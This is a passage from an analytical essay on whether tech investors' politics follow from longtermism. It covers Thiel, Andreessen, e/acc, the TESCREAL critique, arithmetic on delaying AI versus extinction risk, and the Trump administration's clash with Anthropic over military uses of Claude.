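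Thiel's use of scripture is weaker still. He attributes the slogan "peace and safety" to the Antichrist based on a verse in 1 Thessalonians. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, a hostile commentary with long extracts from the transcripts, calls this reading disputed. In the verse, people are saying "peace and safety" when sudden destruction strikes. Read that way, it describes complacent people, and it would fit those who play down the dangers of AI at least as well as those who warn of them. Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's view of AI regulation incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

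Large parts of the lectures had little to do with AI. In the third, according to Reason, Thiel called tax treaties, financial surveillance and economic sanctions parts of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that it had become difficult to hide money. He described the United States as both the most likely seat of a world state and the most likely *katechon*, a biblical term for whatever holds the Antichrist back. Arc traces the core of this thinking to Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party and feared a "satanic unification of the world".

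Critics suspect that Thiel has found a religious argument for old business interests. Fortune (2026) observes that he opposed the regulatory state on political and economic grounds for decades before he called it spiritually dangerous. His targets include people who want Palantir, the data-analysis company he co-founded, to explain its surveillance algorithms. The suspicion is reasonable, and Palantir's work for governments is hard to reconcile with his fear of surveillance. He conceded in the lectures that companies such as PayPal and Palantir get "partially co-opted". Still, his interests do not make the argument wrong. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account by Thiel's friend Lonsdale, quotes a plainer version of it, that one-world governance is "the default political solution people have for all these existential risks". A secular reader can take that seriously,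 because governments have often used emergencies to gain powers and then kept them.

Thiel disagrees with AI safety researchers mainly about how powerful AI will be. In the same 2025 interview with Douthat, he guessed that AI would matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. If he is right, a global authority to control AI would be an absurd overreaction. A treaty to slow AI down looks much more reasonable if machines may soon outthink everyone on Earth. Thiel has said little in public about the arguments that persuaded Tallinn.

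Thiel has written about the Antichrist as well as lecturing on him. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things, he and Sam Wolfe argue that nuclear weapons destroyed people's optimism about science and made world government seem necessary. They trace the figure of the Antichrist through four works of fiction, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* to the manga *One Piece*. One of their examples is Ozymandias, a billionaire in the comic *Watchmen*, who kills millions in a fake alien invasion so that the frightened superpowers will unite. They do not name anyone in AI safety. A second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, also in First Things, followed his lectures in Rome in March 2026. Thiel evidently still uses the longtermists' vocabulary when it suits him, since he lists AI there among the "existential dangers" that young people understand and fear, alongside climate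 change, demographic collapse and nuclear weapons.

In 2026 Thiel criticized Pope Leo XIV, who had published an encyclical on AI in May. At Aspen, he argued that the encyclical could slow only the American side of a race with China and concluded, to laughter from the audience, that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists", according to the National Catholic Reporter.

That autumn Thiel began another series in Nashville. In *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*, Motycka reports that the organisers banned journalists, pens and notebooks, but that transcripts and recordings reached the local paper within an hour of the end of the first lecture. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, relays Politico's account of the recordings, in which Thiel accused Barack Obama and the pope of exploiting the unpopularity of AI and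 said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". She also points out how isolated he has become within the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow how quickly their models gain new abilities, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Amodei.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen never funded AI safety or showed much sympathy for it. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, he wrote that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code and does not want anything. But Bostrom's fear of badly chosen goals does not depend on machines having human desires, just as a chess program can beat a person without wanting to win.

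Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" came out in October 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, and a tirade against institutions and risk management. Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he says that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades under names including "existential risk", which he lists first, "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He treats AI safety and AI ethics as one opponent, though people in the two fields were quarrelling with each other at the time.

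Yet Andreessen also appeals to a vast future. He calls the Earth "dramatically underpopulated", and Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) highlighted his vision of 50 billion people settling other planets. Longtermists such as Bostrom and Ord also hope for a large and lasting civilisation in space. Andreessen leaves out their reason for caution, which is that extinction would be a greater loss if more people could live in the future.

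One of Marc Andreessen's arguments for developing AI quickly does not depend on the interests of future generations. He writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down would lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he would have made a powerful case if he had stopped at the benefits and left out the list of enemies.

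Andreessen never discusses when a delay would save more lives than it lost. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion). The charge of murder therefore holds only if the risk from AI is tiny or a delay would barely reduce it. Andreessen believes the risk is tiny, but the survey that Alexander cites shows that many AI researchers disagree.

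Andreessen has not retreated from his manifesto. This January, his and Horowitz's investment firm reposted a 2023 podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026), in which they present the essay as a case for growth, progress and abundance. Andreessen has also put money into a super PAC that opposes strict AI laws.

### Effective accelerationism

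Beff Jezos, the online name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google, appears near the top of the manifesto's list of "patron saints". Verdon and a few other anonymous writers started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in 2022. The name parodies effective altruism. Supporters want technology and AI to advance as fast as possible, and they call people who want to slow AI down "decels". Andreessen and other investors added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles, which turned a joke among programmers into a recognisable position in Silicon Valley.

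Verdon bases his argument on a view held by some physicists, that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself into forms that use up more of it. He sees life, markets and AI as successive results of this tendency, and concludes that people should help it along by letting civilisation grow and capture ever more energy. In their 2022 notes on the movement's principles, he and a co-author write that they have no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. On this point e/acc comes close to successionism, though many who use the label seem only to want less regulation and more building.

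The step from physics to ethics does not work, because a natural tendency is not necessarily good. If physics guaranteed growth, nobody would need to campaign for it, and if it does not, Verdon needs another reason to prefer growth to caution. A better argument for e/acc is political. Its supporters fear that a few companies and governments will use safety rules to keep powerful AI for themselves, so many of them favour publishing models openly. People who worry about AI can share that fear. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a compromise called "d/acc", under which people would mainly speed up defensive technologies such as vaccines and secure software.

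### Who took what

The table leaves out Musk and lists only what each person took or rejected in public.

| Person | Taken up | Rejected or left out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Early AI risk research; fear of a permanent dictatorship | Slowing AI; global governance | MIRI's donor list; interviews, lectures and essays |
| Andreessen | A vast future in space | Existential risk as a reason for caution | His 2023 manifesto |
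| Verdon | Growth on a cosmic scale | Caution; loyalty to humanity | His 2022 notes on e/acc |
| The Collinses | Shaping the values of future people | Counting on persuasion more than birth rates | Their public statements |
| Cummings | Warnings about pandemics and AI | Arguments from distant generations | His 2019 blog posts |
| Johnson | Ord's image of a young humanity | Ord's ranking of risks | His 2021 UN speech |
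| Sunak | Extinction risk from AI | Early regulation | His 2023 speech; the Bletchley declaration |
| Tallinn | AI risk as a funding priority | None known | His grants and investments |
| Moskovitz | AI safety and pandemic prevention | Putting the far future above all else | His foundation's grants |
| Bankman-Fried | Earning to give; pandemic prevention | Honesty with customers | Donation records; his criminal case |

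These cases fit poorly with Gyauch-Lewis's claim that the Silicon Valley elite embraced effective altruism to justify an oligarchy. Her claim is somewhat plausible for Bankman-Fried, whose reputation as a philanthropist helped him win trust he did not deserve. But Thiel and Andreessen want to invest and build with few restraints, and they defend that freedom by attacking effective altruism. If the movement had given men in their position a convenient excuse, they would have had good reason to keep its ideas.

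## Do the investors' conclusions follow from longtermism?

Although Thiel and Andreessen attack longtermists, they could still reason as longtermists do. But none of the policies that right-wing investors favour follows from longtermism alone. Each needs at least one further premise about facts or morals. The critics have a stronger case when they say that strong longtermists give present suffering too little weight, and that longtermists have not explained who should decide for everyone else.

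Critics tend to run four accusations together:

- Longtermism implies right-wing policy, so anyone who accepts its premises must accept the policy too.
- Longtermism invites right-wing policy. The premises leave the question open, but longtermist reasoning makes such conclusions easy to reach and hard to rule out.
- Longtermism supplies excuses to investors who wanted these policies anyway.
- Longtermism shares only some vocabulary with the investors, who talk about existential threats and the distant future without reasoning as longtermists do.

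If the investors' conclusions require even one premise that longtermism doesn't supply, longtermism doesn't imply them. The investors could still be using it as an excuse, since that depends on their motives. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, The New Republic's review of MacAskill's book, treats Musk's praise for the book as the best clue to what longtermism's influence really means, but that praise is compatible with all four accusations.

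### Future people against present ones

Torres makes the moral case against longtermism in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs. Suppose you could either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001 percent of the 10<sup>23</sup> people who might live if humanity settled our supercluster. That percentage comes to 10 billion people, ten times as many. A longtermist who decides by the numbers should therefore benefit the future people instead of the poor.

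In a second example, which involves probability, one button saves a million people who are alive now, and the other lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. If 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, the second button saves 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup>, or a million, lives in expectation, so a strong longtermist would consider the two equally good. Torres finds this appalling but represents the view accurately, since Greaves and MacAskill state the same equivalence in their own paper.

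Torres also quotes the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later oversaw grants to Bostrom's institute. Beckstead reasoned that people in rich countries are more productive and innovative, so helping them has larger effects on the future. He concluded that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

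In practice, other things are far from equal. Bednets save a life for about $4,000. If it cost $1 million to save a life in a rich country, a donor would have to value that life 250 times as highly to prefer saving it. But this reply makes priority for the poor depend on their lives costing less to save. Longtermists count everyone's welfare equally but can still rank people by how useful they are to the future. Beckstead's passage is the best evidence Torres cites that longtermism invites conclusions most people would find ugly.

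A forum essay, *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, accuses Torres of misrepresenting longtermists and ignoring how much they differ. This is fair where Torres treats strong longtermism as the only kind. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, adds that hardly anyone lives by these thought experiments. People who have changed careers because of AI usually think a catastrophe is fairly likely within decades, and nobody seems to change careers over a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers in the movement mostly treat arguments from minuscule probabilities as a paradox they would like to solve. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled account of where to stop following such arguments, and that the subject makes effective altruists uncomfortable.

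Torres also thinks longtermism gives the rich a conclusion they welcome about climate change, which is that they need not worry much about warming unless it runs out of control. Brennan replies that longtermism should make people more worried about the climate. If Ord is right that climate change has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a longtermist has reason to consider grounding the world's aeroplanes for a while. Longtermists don't campaign for that, because they think AI is about a hundred times as dangerous. Brennan concludes that the dispute is really about how dangerous AI is, and that the philosophy hardly matters. That is mostly right, but the philosophy does matter to someone deciding how much to spend on addressing warming that would kill millions of people but leave humanity's prospects intact.

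### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres make a historical argument as well as a moral one. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The extropians of the early 1990s were the first organised transhumanists. Singularitarians expect a machine to improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people, and cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe. In the Truthdig article *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top, because longtermism combines the others' themes into one view of what the future should be.

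Gebru and Torres (2024) trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first wave of eugenicists tried to change populations over generations by controlling who had children. After genetic engineering arrived, a second wave hoped to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres connect the two waves through transhumanism, which first-wave eugenicists developed. They argue that all seven TESCREAL ideologies share this ancestry and many of the same members, and that all promise utopia while warning of apocalypse. They also argue that these ideologies attract people who are preoccupied with IQ and often hold discriminatory attitudes. They name eight current or former billionaires who hold some of these views or share the vision, including Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Tallinn,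 Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

The paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. According to its abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety, because engineers test a product against its intended uses. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a definite purpose instead. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they also argue that companies use the language of safety to evade accountability.

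Other writers have taken the thesis further. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the humanity these movements promise to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people, and that fear of an apocalypse drives the movements to build AGI first. Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL* argues that the bundle helps to explain Silicon Valley's turn to the right. *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, from It's Her Factory, makes the broadest claim, calling TESCREAL "neoreaction that leans analytic". Neoreactionaries, such as the blogger Curtis Yarvin, want to replace democracy with something like a monarchy. If that description of TESCREAL were accurate, longtermism would come close to implying right-wing policy.

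The history is partly right. Bostrom has been a transhumanist, took part in the extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by genetic selection. His old email and the crowd at Manifest show that these circles have tolerated racist ideas to some extent. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true or what follows from it. The premise that future people count equally implies nothing about intelligence or heredity, and it contradicts the old eugenicists' belief that some people's lives matter less.

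Brennan grants that the label is useful for identifying shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will shape it, and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. People in Silicon Valley often miss these assumptions because they mostly talk to others who share them. Brennan compares an outsider to a medieval peasant who, listening to Republicans and Democrats, would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres infers a single ideology from these shared assumptions, as if anyone who accepted one view in the acronym accepted the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

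The sociologist James Hughes and the postdoctoral researcher Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL thesis from the left, and discuss their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the technology elite, but they liken the thesis to a conspiracy theory and argue that it leaves out the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies. The comparison is too strong, because it is not paranoid to point out that the same people keep turning up in overlapping movements. Their point about the progressive wings is better, and the surveys of effective altruists support it.

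Torres's own account of the bundle's internal divisions also counts heavily against the claim that the investors' conclusions follow from longtermism. Torres said that accelerationists and "doomers" share a vision of the future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. If the same vision leads to a ban on AI when that risk seems high and to a race when it seems low, the vision does not imply either policy. Torres could answer that this misses what is most alarming, because both sides want a posthuman future that most people never asked for. That is a serious complaint, but it concerns who gets to choose the future, and it applies to Tallinn and Moskovitz as much as to Thiel.

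### Crary on what longtermists cannot see

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary gives the best argument that longtermism invites conservative politics. She attributes the problem mainly to the method longtermists adopted from effective altruism, rather than to longtermism's donors or its founders' prejudices.

Longtermists compare outcomes by how much wellbeing each contains, and they try to do this impartially, from what some philosophers call the point of view of the universe. Crary argues that nobody can recognise injustice from this point of view. To understand why one group keeps suffering at the hands of another, you need to know the history and the institutions that reproduce the harm, and a total of wellbeing leaves these out. She concludes that people who use this method will prefer remedies that work within existing institutions. Such remedies don't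 threaten wealthy donors, and she thinks this explains the movement's success better than the quality of its ideas does.

Crary's main example is climate change. She finds that Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements on emissions but hardly consider deeper social change. MacAskill praises young climate activists for increasing support for climate pledges. Peter Singer proposes a compromise, which is to drop the preoccupation with extinction and fight poverty, because he thinks this is as likely as almost anything to improve the long-run future. Crary also rejects this compromise, and thinks that effective altruism without longtermism would be just as blind to injustice.

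This is a largely accurate description of the movement's habits. But Crary goes too far in trying to show that longtermists *cannot* criticise the economic system, because some of them have done so.

### Socialist conclusions from the same premises

In September 2022 Jacobin, which has since attacked effective altruism for funding itself, published Garrison Lovely's essay *The socialist case for longtermism* (2022). Lovely writes that socialists want to move power from a ruling class to the mass of working people, but sometimes overlook the power that everyone alive has over people not yet born. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which I leave broken glass in the woods and a girl cuts herself on it a hundred years later. I am still to blame, even though she had not been born when I left it. Lovely argues that socialists already accept this when they talk about the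 climate, and that they should not discount people who are distant in time any more than people on the other side of the world.

The essay shows that socialism and longtermism are compatible. Nikhil Venkatesh, a philosopher at King's College London, goes further and argues that concern for long-term welfare supports making economies less capitalist.

One of his arguments is that market prices leave out most effects on future people. Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction an externality, such as the harm a factory does to others by polluting a river. Future people cannot buy or sell anything today, so nearly everything we do to them is an externality. Preventing extinction is an extreme case. A company whose technology made humanity safer would invest too little in it, because billions of the people who benefited would not have paid for it. A company with a slightly useful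 but very dangerous technology might deploy it at a profit, because most of the expected harm would fall on others.

His other argument is that interest rates lead investors to discount the far future. Long-term American government bonds have returned about 1.7 percent a year after inflation. An investor who can earn that will prefer $20 now to $100 in a century, since $20 would grow to about $108 by then. For the same reason, the investor would prefer $20 now to $400 million in a thousand years. Longtermists reject discounting the welfare of future people at such rates, but under capitalism, investors who use these rates make many of the most important decisions.

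Venkatesh is less confident that longtermists should want to replace capitalism altogether, and he has to answer the objection that capitalism produces faster growth. His conclusion therefore needs extra factual premises too, such as that a less capitalist government would plan further ahead, which elected governments often fail to do. Still, he starts from premises that Greaves and MacAskill share and reaches roughly the opposite of Andreessen's economic views, which would be impossible if longtermism implied right-wing policy.

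Crary could reply that Venkatesh still leaves out justice, because he criticises capitalism for being inefficient. His remark that longtermists have typically defended capitalism or kept quiet about it also partly supports her. Together, their arguments suggest that longtermists can question the economic order but usually haven't.

### Becker on excuses

The science journalist Adam Becker accuses the investors of using longtermism as an excuse. His 2025 book *More Everything Forever* attacks the plans of Musk, Andreessen, Jeff Bezos and others for space, AI and endless growth. In Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he says these ideas appeal to billionaires because they provide "all kinds of excuses" for what the billionaires already want to do. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that the ideas also give "moral absolution"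 by persuading rich men that their interests coincide with humanity's.

Becker also calls these men true believers. The two claims are consistent, because people often sincerely believe what suits them, but this makes his accusation hard to test. It helps to check whether an investor gave a longtermist reason for what he did. Musk gave one when he explained why he wanted more pay from Tesla, but not for closing USAID, which he defended by talking about fraud. Andreessen could hardly use existential risk as an excuse, because he treats the idea as an enemy.

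Some of Becker's best examples are about climate change. He recalls in an interview with Takver, in *Tech Billionaires’ AI Space Empire Fantasies*, that Sam Altman suggested asking a superintelligent machine for three wishes to deal with global warming. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has argued that the world will miss its climate goals anyway and should use the energy to get to AGI. Both men have money or careers in the AI industry, which would benefit, so their arguments look like excuses. But neither argument depends on the number of future people. Altman and Schmidt expect AI to fix the climate, and a longtermist who doubted that would want to cut emissions now.

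A reviewer of *More Everything Forever* on the EA Forum complains that Becker treats longtermists as naive utilitarians who would break any rule to increase total welfare, and barely mentions how much money effective altruists have given to the poor. Becker also writes that Ord and MacAskill disagree with mainstream science about extreme climate change. The reviewer traced this claim to a philosopher's book review and an article by Torres, which are poor evidence of what most climate scientists think.

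### Why the arithmetic favours safety

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which Musk called likely the most important paper ever written, begins with an argument that sounds accelerationist. Bostrom supposes that our supercluster has 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that about 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around each, which makes 10<sup>23</sup> people at any one time. If each person lives for a century, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, every second of delay in settling those stars means about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> fewer lives. It seems to follow that technology should advance as fast as possible.

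Bostrom then compares the cost of arriving late with the cost of never arriving. Let *T* be the number of years that the settled future could last, and suppose each year is equally good. A delay of *d* years loses *d*/*T* of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by *p* gains *p* of the total. The two are equal when *d* = *pT*. If *T* is a billion years and *p* is one percentage point, then

*d* = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

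Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom puts the acceptable delay at more than ten million years. He concludes that someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

By the same formula, a longtermist may take very little risk for the sake of speed. Arriving ten years sooner is worth 10/1,000,000,000 of the future, so it justifies raising the chance of extinction by at most one in a hundred million. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is ten million times as large.

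Speed matters much more to people who care only about those already alive. Bostrom grants that they should want new technology in time to save or extend their own lives. Andreessen's charge of murder fits this view. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents his argument as a longtermist obligation, but he means the deaths of people alive today. If only the living count, a one-year delay in an AI that would prevent every death would need to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Longtermism makes the case for haste much weaker, because adding even the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's futures, with 10<sup>14</sup> people, lowers that threshold about 12,500-fold, to 0.00006 percentage points.

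Bostrom's result depends on the strong assumption that humanity will be safe for an extremely long time once it gets through the present danger. Becker relies on the philosopher David Thorstad, who sees no good evidence for this. If the risk instead stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 in every future century, a humanity that survived this century could expect only about five more. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 0.01 × 500, or five years, rather than ten million. A one-year delay would have to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Delay might still be justified, but the case for it would no longer be overwhelming, and longtermists would have to argue about AI policy in much the same terms as everyone else.

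An accelerationist could also argue that AI will protect us from other dangers, so delay is itself risky. Ord's rough estimates put the total risk this century at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves about 1 in 15 for everything else, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Even if safe AI immediately ended all those other dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from AI from 10 percent to below 9.93 percent. To defend speed on longtermist grounds, someone would have to show that AI is far safer than Ord thinks or that waiting would hardly make it safer, and neither claim is part of longtermism.

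### Moral limits and moral uncertainty

Ord and MacAskill both think there are moral limits on what people may do for the sake of the future. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers not to think that enormous stakes justify doing whatever it takes. He also defends reducing existential risk on several grounds besides the number of future lives, such as our duties to past generations and the virtues a civilisation should have. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when this would bring about the best outcome. Torres has acknowledged that longtermists need not be utilitarians.

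Both philosophers also advise people who are unsure which moral theory is right to give some weight to several of them. Someone who thinks utilitarianism is probably true then still has a reason not to do things that most other theories condemn.

Crary acknowledges this and still finds "frighteningly few safeguards" in longtermist reasoning. She has a point, because the simplest way of handling moral uncertainty gives little protection. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that only people alive today matter and 1 percent sure that all 10<sup>14</sup> future people matter equally. Multiplying each number by its probability still gives future people a weight of 10<sup>12</sup> lives, over a hundred times the world's present population, so their interests decide the matter. Ord has worked on an alternative in which each theory gets votes in proportion to its plausibility, as in a parliament,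 so that no theory wins merely because its numbers are bigger. This works better, but philosophers have not agreed on the bargaining rules.

A rule against doing harm also protects the poor less than it seems to. It clearly forbids killing people to prevent extinction, and arguably forbids cutting off medicine that patients depend on, but it does not require donors to keep buying bednets. Strong longtermists have only their calculations and their sense of decency to guide them on that question.

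### Four policies

The table gives the main premises that someone would have to add to longtermism to support each policy, and the accusation that fits best.

| Policy | Extra factual premise | Extra moral premise | Accusation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling Mars urgently | A self-sufficient colony is possible soon and protects against the largest risks | None | Supplies an excuse |
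| Raising birth rates | More births now improve the long-run future | Adding happy people makes the world better | Invites it |
| Cutting aid | The money goes to something much better for the far future | We may abandon people who need help now | Invites it, in the strong form |
| Speeding up AI | AI is very safe, or waiting won't make it safer | None, or that only people alive today matter | Shares vocabulary |

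#### Settling Mars

Musk's plan to colonize Mars fails on factual grounds. Becker doubts that a colony will be possible in the foreseeable future. Mars has too much radiation, too little gravity, no air and toxic soil, and asteroids hit it more often than they hit Earth. He adds that Earth was a nicer place than Mars even after the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Musk wants a million people there by 2050, according to Undark's *A Skeptical Look at Grand Designs for the Future* (2025). At a hundred people per rocket, over ten times as many as have ever flown together, that would take 10,000 flights.

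Even a colony that removed all natural risk, which Ord puts at 1 in 10,000, would do only as much good as lowering the risk from AI by a thousandth of its present size. There is also no hurry to settle space for its own sake, because by Bostrom's formula, waiting a thousand years would lose only a millionth of the future's value.

Becker also quotes the astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz, who thinks billionaires prefer to talk about asteroids because nobody can blame them for one. This is speculation about motives, but it would explain why Musk dwells on a risk that longtermists consider tiny.

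#### Raising birth rates

Pronatalists can find more support in longtermist philosophy. Many people think it is good to make existing people happier but neither good nor bad to create additional happy people, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. Crary points out that longtermists tend to reject this view and hold that an extra person with a good enough life makes the world better, though she considers the whole question empty. Anyone who agrees with the longtermists on this has some reason to welcome more births.

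That reason is weaker than it looks. A billion additional births would equal one hundred-thousandth of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would do as much good. Longtermism also doesn't determine how to raise birth rates. Conservatives might promote traditional families, and social democrats might pay for nurseries and parental leave.

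#### Cutting aid

Torres's argument is strongest here. If a government moved $10 billion from malaria programmes that save a life for every $4,000 to pandemic prevention, about 2.5 million people would die. Assuming 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, a strong longtermist who only compared the expected number of lives saved and lost would approve if the money lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0000025 percentage points. Nobody could measure a change that small, and nearly everyone would want far better evidence before letting 2.5 million people die.

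Brennan offers two replies. The first is that the best opportunities to help the future run out as donors fund them, so a sensible funder supports the best opportunities in several areas, including global health. The second is that what is good for people in the short run is usually good in the long run, because humanity will cope better with later dangers if more people are healthy and educated. Both replies are reasonable, and large funders do divide their money. But they make help for the poor depend on whether it also serves the future or is especially cost-effective. Most people think we owe help to a child with malaria whatever the effect on the distant future, and weak longtermists can agree.

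USAID was a different case, because nobody moved its money to preventing extinction.

#### Speeding up AI

Andreessen and the accelerationists share longtermists' hope for a vast civilisation but reject their estimate of the danger, so their position on AI resembles longtermism mostly in vocabulary. If longtermism supports any of the investors' conclusions about AI, it is that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do. Some longtermists make this argument for haste. Anthropic's staff include effective altruists who accept something like it, and Musk says much the same about his own company. The argument also assumes that one's own company is more careful than its rivals and that joining the race does not speed up the others. Each company has an obvious interest in believing both.

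### Who decides for the future?

Becker objects to rule by engineers because it has "no democratic accountability". He thinks people who are good at technical problems tend to believe they can solve any problem, including political ones. Longtermists are open to the same objection even when their conclusions are humane, because those conclusions depend heavily on numbers that very few people can check. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 existential risk from AI is his own considered judgement. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, AI would be no more dangerous than he estimates climate change to be, and the movement has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the premise that it is much more dangerous. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Becker interviewed, doubts that surveys of experts help much, since they leave AGI undefined and do not reach a representative sample.

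The problem is worse for future people, because they cannot vote or complain. Lovely takes this as a reason to protect them. They also cannot contradict a billionaire, or anyone else, who claims to speak for them.

Longtermists have a reply to the fear of oligarchy. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* counts the permanent, worldwide establishment of unjust institutions as an existential risk, alongside extinction. By that standard, longtermists should be among the firmest opponents of a few men gaining lasting control over governments or AI. However, the standard doesn't specify who should make decisions while people try to prevent this.

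Brennan defends the movement's attempts to influence governments by pointing out that every social movement raises money and lobbies officials. Few movements, however, depend so heavily on a handful of donors. Crary's complaint that large foundations take over areas of public life without anyone voting for it applies as much to Coefficient Giving as to any conservative billionaire.

The question is most pressing for AI companies. Someone who believes AI has a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity, but builds it anyway in the hope of a much better future, is gambling with eight billion lives. Strong longtermists can calculate whether the gamble is worth taking, but the calculation does not include whether those people have agreed to it. The moral limits that Ord and MacAskill describe seem to require some form of consent, such as a decision by elected governments, but neither philosopher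 has worked out in detail what would be enough.

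## Why did the Trump administration turn against effective altruism?

Trump's officials attacked effective altruism mainly to discredit calls to regulate or slow AI, which often came from people with ties to the movement. Their hostility predated the campaign of September 2026, as Trump's advisers had been complaining about AI safety since early 2025 and the Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over a contract. Some of the critics also sincerely objected on moral grounds to the movement's view that a stranger's welfare counts as much as a neighbour's.

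### Vance and Sacks in 2025

In his first month as vice-president, J. D. Vance made two arguments that Trump's allies later combined against effective altruism, though he did not name the movement. On Fox News in late January 2025, he said that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and only after that the rest of the world. He called this a Christian idea, and Pope Francis disputed it in a letter to American bishops. At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Vance said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that large companies may ask for safety rules to hurt their competitors.

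That May, Vance told Ross Douthat that he had read a forecast of how AI could go catastrophically wrong, and that it worried him. But he doubted that the United States could risk pausing if China carried on.

Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, criticized particular people. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fear of AI. Sacks replied that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted rules written to suit itself. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) quotes his broader accusation that the ultimate aim is "Global AI Governance", which Sacks called "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions".

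The charge of regulatory capture is weak. The main state law that Anthropic supported in 2025, California's SB 53, puts its heaviest requirements on AI developers with revenues above $500 million. That group includes Anthropic but excludes most start-ups, so the law is a poor way to keep small competitors out. The charge about global governance fits Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban, better than it fits Anthropic, which lobbied California's state government.

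### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Effective altruism first drew the Pentagon's anger through a contract dispute with Anthropic. The military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks through the company's partnership with Palantir. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of the model. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

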